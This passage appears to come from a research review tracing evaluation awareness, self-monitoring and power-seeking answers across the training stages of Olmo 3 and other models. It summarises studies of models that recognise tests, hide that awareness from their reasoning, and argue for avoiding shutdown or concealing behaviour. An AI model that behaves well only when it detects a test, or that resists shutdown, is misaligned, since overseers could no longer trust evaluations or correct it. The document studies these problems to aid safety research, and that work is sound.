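If self-monitoring comes from post-training, editing the pretraining text should have little effect on it, and developers should concentrate on preference pairs and rewards. If it comes from pretraining, editing the text might help, but only where the ability depends on the text's subject. Training on text about any subject can produce calibrated answer probabilities and recognition of familiar names, so a developer could delete every page about AI without affecting either ability. Deleting those pages is more likely to change what the model learns about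 how an AI talks about itself.

The hypotheses also imply different times to test a model. If the ability is inherited, a suitable prompt should reveal it in the base model, so a developer could look for it before any post-training. Testing only the finished assistant might miss it, because post-training may have taught the assistant to deny having it. But if post-training builds the ability, failing to find it in the base model is little evidence that the assistant will lack it. Olmo distinguished trials with an injected concept from trials without one only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), so a developer who stopped testing after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would have missed this ability.

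Honest self-report should be easier to train if the signal already exists. Training then only has to connect the signal to words, using examples whose correct answers vary with the model's actual state. If there is no signal, the model can still do well in training by learning which questions usually call for doubt. On familiar questions, its answers may look just like honest reports. To tell the two apart, researchers can train a control model on shuffled labels, as Cacioli did, or change the model's internal state and check whether the report changes too.

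An ability inherited from pretraining may be difficult to remove if it is useful for something else. A base model that can tell exam questions from private messages will predict both better. Penalizing the model for mentioning tests discourages the mentions without discouraging the underlying distinction. If a stage of post-training builds an ability, changing that stage might prevent it, but the ability could also be a by-product of training that developers want to keep. In Olmo, preference training on almost any subject improved the detection of injections.

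### Evaluation awareness by training stage

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that a prompt comes from a test rather than ordinary use. It is closely related to self-monitoring but is not a standard case of it, because it concerns the model's situation more than its knowledge or internal state. It matters because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

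In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for evaluation awareness in the base version of Olmo 3 and in the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. At each layer, they took the average difference in last-token activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction. They then scored real chat requests and questions from MASK, a test of honesty, by how far each prompt's activations pointed along that direction.

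The scores already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models. The separation improved after SFT and then stayed about the same. The directions from the three later checkpoints were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one, far higher than the cosines for random directions. SFT therefore seems to have adjusted a direction that the base model already largely had.

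However, every checkpoint read the same 16 pairs. The direction must partly represent the words that distinguish a user from an evaluator, and two models could represent those words similarly without either having a general concept of a test. Some layers of the Olmo models also did worse than chance, so reporting the best layer makes the result look stronger.

Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge whether responses to 1,000 MASK prompts showed awareness of being tested. In the table, "any sign" includes signs that GPT-5.4 rated as weak or ambiguous.

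| Checkpoint | 7B, any sign | 7B, clear sign | 32B, any sign | 32B, clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| After RL | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The increase after SFT consists entirely of weak or ambiguous signs. Clear signs were slightly more common in the base models, though they never appeared in more than 16 of 3,000 responses.

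The probe's scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the highest correlation from random directions. Steering towards the evaluator side of the direction did make responses mention evaluation more, even in the base models. This effect grew over post-training in the 7B model but was strongest in the base version of the 32B model. Steering may just make the word "evaluator" more likely, so the effect doesn't show that a model normally uses this direction to recognise tests.

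### Whether the probes detect tests or their format

A probe can detect the distinctive layout of benchmark questions without any information about whether the prompt is a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary chat requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts.

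When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all the conversational test prompts. But the conversational test prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and the probe had trained on other lines from it, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than a real concept of evaluation.

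The criticism applies only partly to Heidari and colleagues. They built their direction from matched pairs, so format can't have determined it. But they tested it on MASK questions and chat requests, which differ in topic, style and length. Nobody has tried Devbunova's four-way design on Olmo's checkpoints. Until someone does, the evidence that the base model distinguishes tests from ordinary use is suggestive, and the model may partly be responding to format.

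### Where the spoken suspicion comes from

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) counted how often the 32B model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in a test, using eight responses to each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning mentioned it. The rate was much higher during SFT, fell sharply at the DPO checkpoint and rose again by about half on average over the RL run.

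The increase at SFT occurred because Olmo learned to voice suspicion by imitating a model that voiced it. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts in Olmo's training data and found that 21% of the SFT responses, which DeepSeek-R1 had written, mentioned the possibility of a test. The learned behavior is a script in the sense above, whether or not Olmo also has a signal that could make the words accurate.

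The fall at DPO is more puzzling. In the preference pairs, 8% of the preferred responses voiced suspicion, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is lower than 21%. A reader objected that DPO trains on the contrast within each pair, which favours suspicion here, so the absolute rate shouldn't matter. The objection seems right, and some other difference between the responses probably caused the fall.

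Imitation can't explain the rise during RL, because at that stage the model trains on its own responses. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports a similar rise in Claude Opus 4.5, which reached about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. RL may reward models for noticing what a task is meant to test, but Olmo's developers haven't released the responses from this stage, so nobody has been able to test this on the training data.

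### Removing awareness or hiding it

DPO sharply reduced stated suspicion in Bharadwaj and Kirk's experiment but barely changed the direction that Heidari and colleagues measured. It seems to have made models express their awareness less often without removing it. However, the two experiments used different prompts, and the 32B model's rate of mentions in Heidari and colleagues' experiment didn't fall after DPO.

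Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested the problem more directly. They used models that researchers had deliberately trained to write a certain kind of Python annotation more often in apparent tests than in apparent deployment. Resampling parts of a Nemotron model's reasoning removed every detected mention of a test, but the model still used the annotation 7 percentage points more often in apparent tests. In a smaller Qwen experiment, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. These results show that awareness can affect behaviour without appearing in the reasoning, but because the behaviour was deliberately trained, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary assistants.

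A developer who penalizes a model for saying it suspects a test may lose a useful warning without removing the model's awareness of being tested. To show that training had removed this awareness, researchers would have to find that the model behaved the same way in realistic tests as in deployment, and that a probe controlled for format could no longer separate test inputs from deployment inputs.

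### Power-seeking answers during reinforcement learning

Testing after each stage may still not be enough, because a property can rise and fall within a single stage. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think. The prompts were about situations such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed power-seeking or deceptive reasoning.

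| Checkpoint | Responses judged power-seeking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 38% | 28–49% |
| RL, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| RL, step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| End of RL | 12% | 5–20% |

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would suggest that post-training steadily reduces power-seeking answers, but stopping at step 200 would suggest that it increases them.

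The sample is too small to support every change in the table. Between SFT and DPO, 18 responses changed to power-seeking and 8 changed away from it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The fall from SFT to the end of RL is better supported. Only 3 responses changed to power-seeking and 13 changed away from it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The peak at step 200 is the highest of 13 intermediate RL checkpoints, so chance probably exaggerates it. A second judge's verdicts matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end of RL.

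The 1,024-token limit that Alparslan and colleagues set on responses may also matter. If later checkpoints reason for longer, more of their responses may be cut off before the model says what it would do. The 32B model's rate also fell, from 36% after SFT to 22% at the end of RL, but the researchers did not test the checkpoints in between. They also didn't test a base model of either size, so the results don't show whether SFT raised or lowered the tendency the models had after pretraining.

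### Choosing a character or becoming one

The prompts in these tests ask what an AI would do, so the answers depend on the character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum post requires some model of its author. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the response in that example.

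This view explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who plants vulnerabilities without being asked is more likely to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same training doesn't have this broad effect, because complying is only evidence of following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite a direction that corresponds to the Assistant's character in tuned models. The same direction exists in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

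On this view, training an assistant to deny having emotions may teach the model that the Assistant is a character who conceals them. Marks and colleagues similarly recommend teaching an assistant to say that it can't disclose its instructions rather than to claim that it has none. These are predictions from the theory, not experimental results. If they are right, the refusal training that seems to make Gemma underreport injections could also make it less honest about other things.

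G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training also changes the model's relation to the character, from simulating the Assistant to acting as it. Post-training normally adjusts only the Assistant's turns and selects responses that are useful as well as likely. Such a model could benefit from recognising that its outputs will shape what it reads next. In addition to lower output entropy on a model's own text, they found that among eight characters played by one Llama model, entropy was lowest when the default Assistant both wrote and read the text. The effect was much weaker in the base model.

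An experiment by Marks and colleagues fits this second view better than a simple version of their own, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly dislikes, and had the model continue the message. In one example, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

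Both views can be partly right. Pretraining could supply the Assistant's traits and vocabulary, while post-training makes it useful for the model to track its own output. But selecting an honest-sounding character doesn't make that character's reports accurate.

### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

If post-training draws on characters from the pretraining text, different text should produce a different assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One model was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often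 the base models chose the misaligned one.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| More AI misbehaviour | 51% | 40% |
| More AI good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues gave their models identical SFT and DPO and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on examples of good AI behaviour then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about AI misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one, so the assistant doesn't simply copy the AI systems in its training text. The study did not use RL, and choosing between two written options is an easy test.

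OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same kind of documents in a more demanding setting. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about either good or bad AI behaviour, then gave it reasoning training that included RL but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the expected differences between the two versions remained but were smaller. On realistic chat tests the two versions mostly scored alike, and on tests of the model as an agent neither differed significantly from a model trained without the documents. The researchers warn that such documents might make a model better at recognising evaluations instead of better behaved.

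The timing of the intervention may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of documents, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. Both models were trained on the same tokens, but the early version made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while the late version was no better than an ordinary model. The early version's advantage over the late one grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model with more training. Late training was enough to improve resistance to attempts to elicit harmful answers.

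Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents added late. Their documents closely resembled the test questions, which may be why adding them late worked. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the post-training data did not match the character from pretraining, so even values present from the first token depended on later training.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects post-training to affect alignment much more than pretraining does. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment about fictional trading ships. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed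 the charter 90% of the time. Replacing only 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

Documents used in training before alignment training still affect a model's values when the alignment training is consistent with more than one set of values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different specifications of how they should behave.

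### Why self-monitoring and goals can have different origins

In the trading experiment, the model that had switched to the cheapest crew still described the charter accurately, and its answers still favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before. Fine-tuning had changed its choices but not how it described itself. In a related RL experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues would have missed the change if they had asked these models about their motives instead of watching their choices.

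Self-description, self-monitoring and motivation can therefore come from different stages of training. A base model may distinguish tests from ordinary requests only because doing so helps it predict text, and RL could later reward behaviour that exploits the distinction. A model could also pick up a harmful tendency from pretraining text and learn to recognise tests only in post-training. Knowing that test awareness came from pretraining would therefore not tell a developer which of the model's uses of that awareness also came from pretraining.

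*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Repeating such interventions at each Olmo checkpoint, with the same change in awareness each time, would show when awareness begins to affect behaviour. This could be long after the model can first recognise a test.
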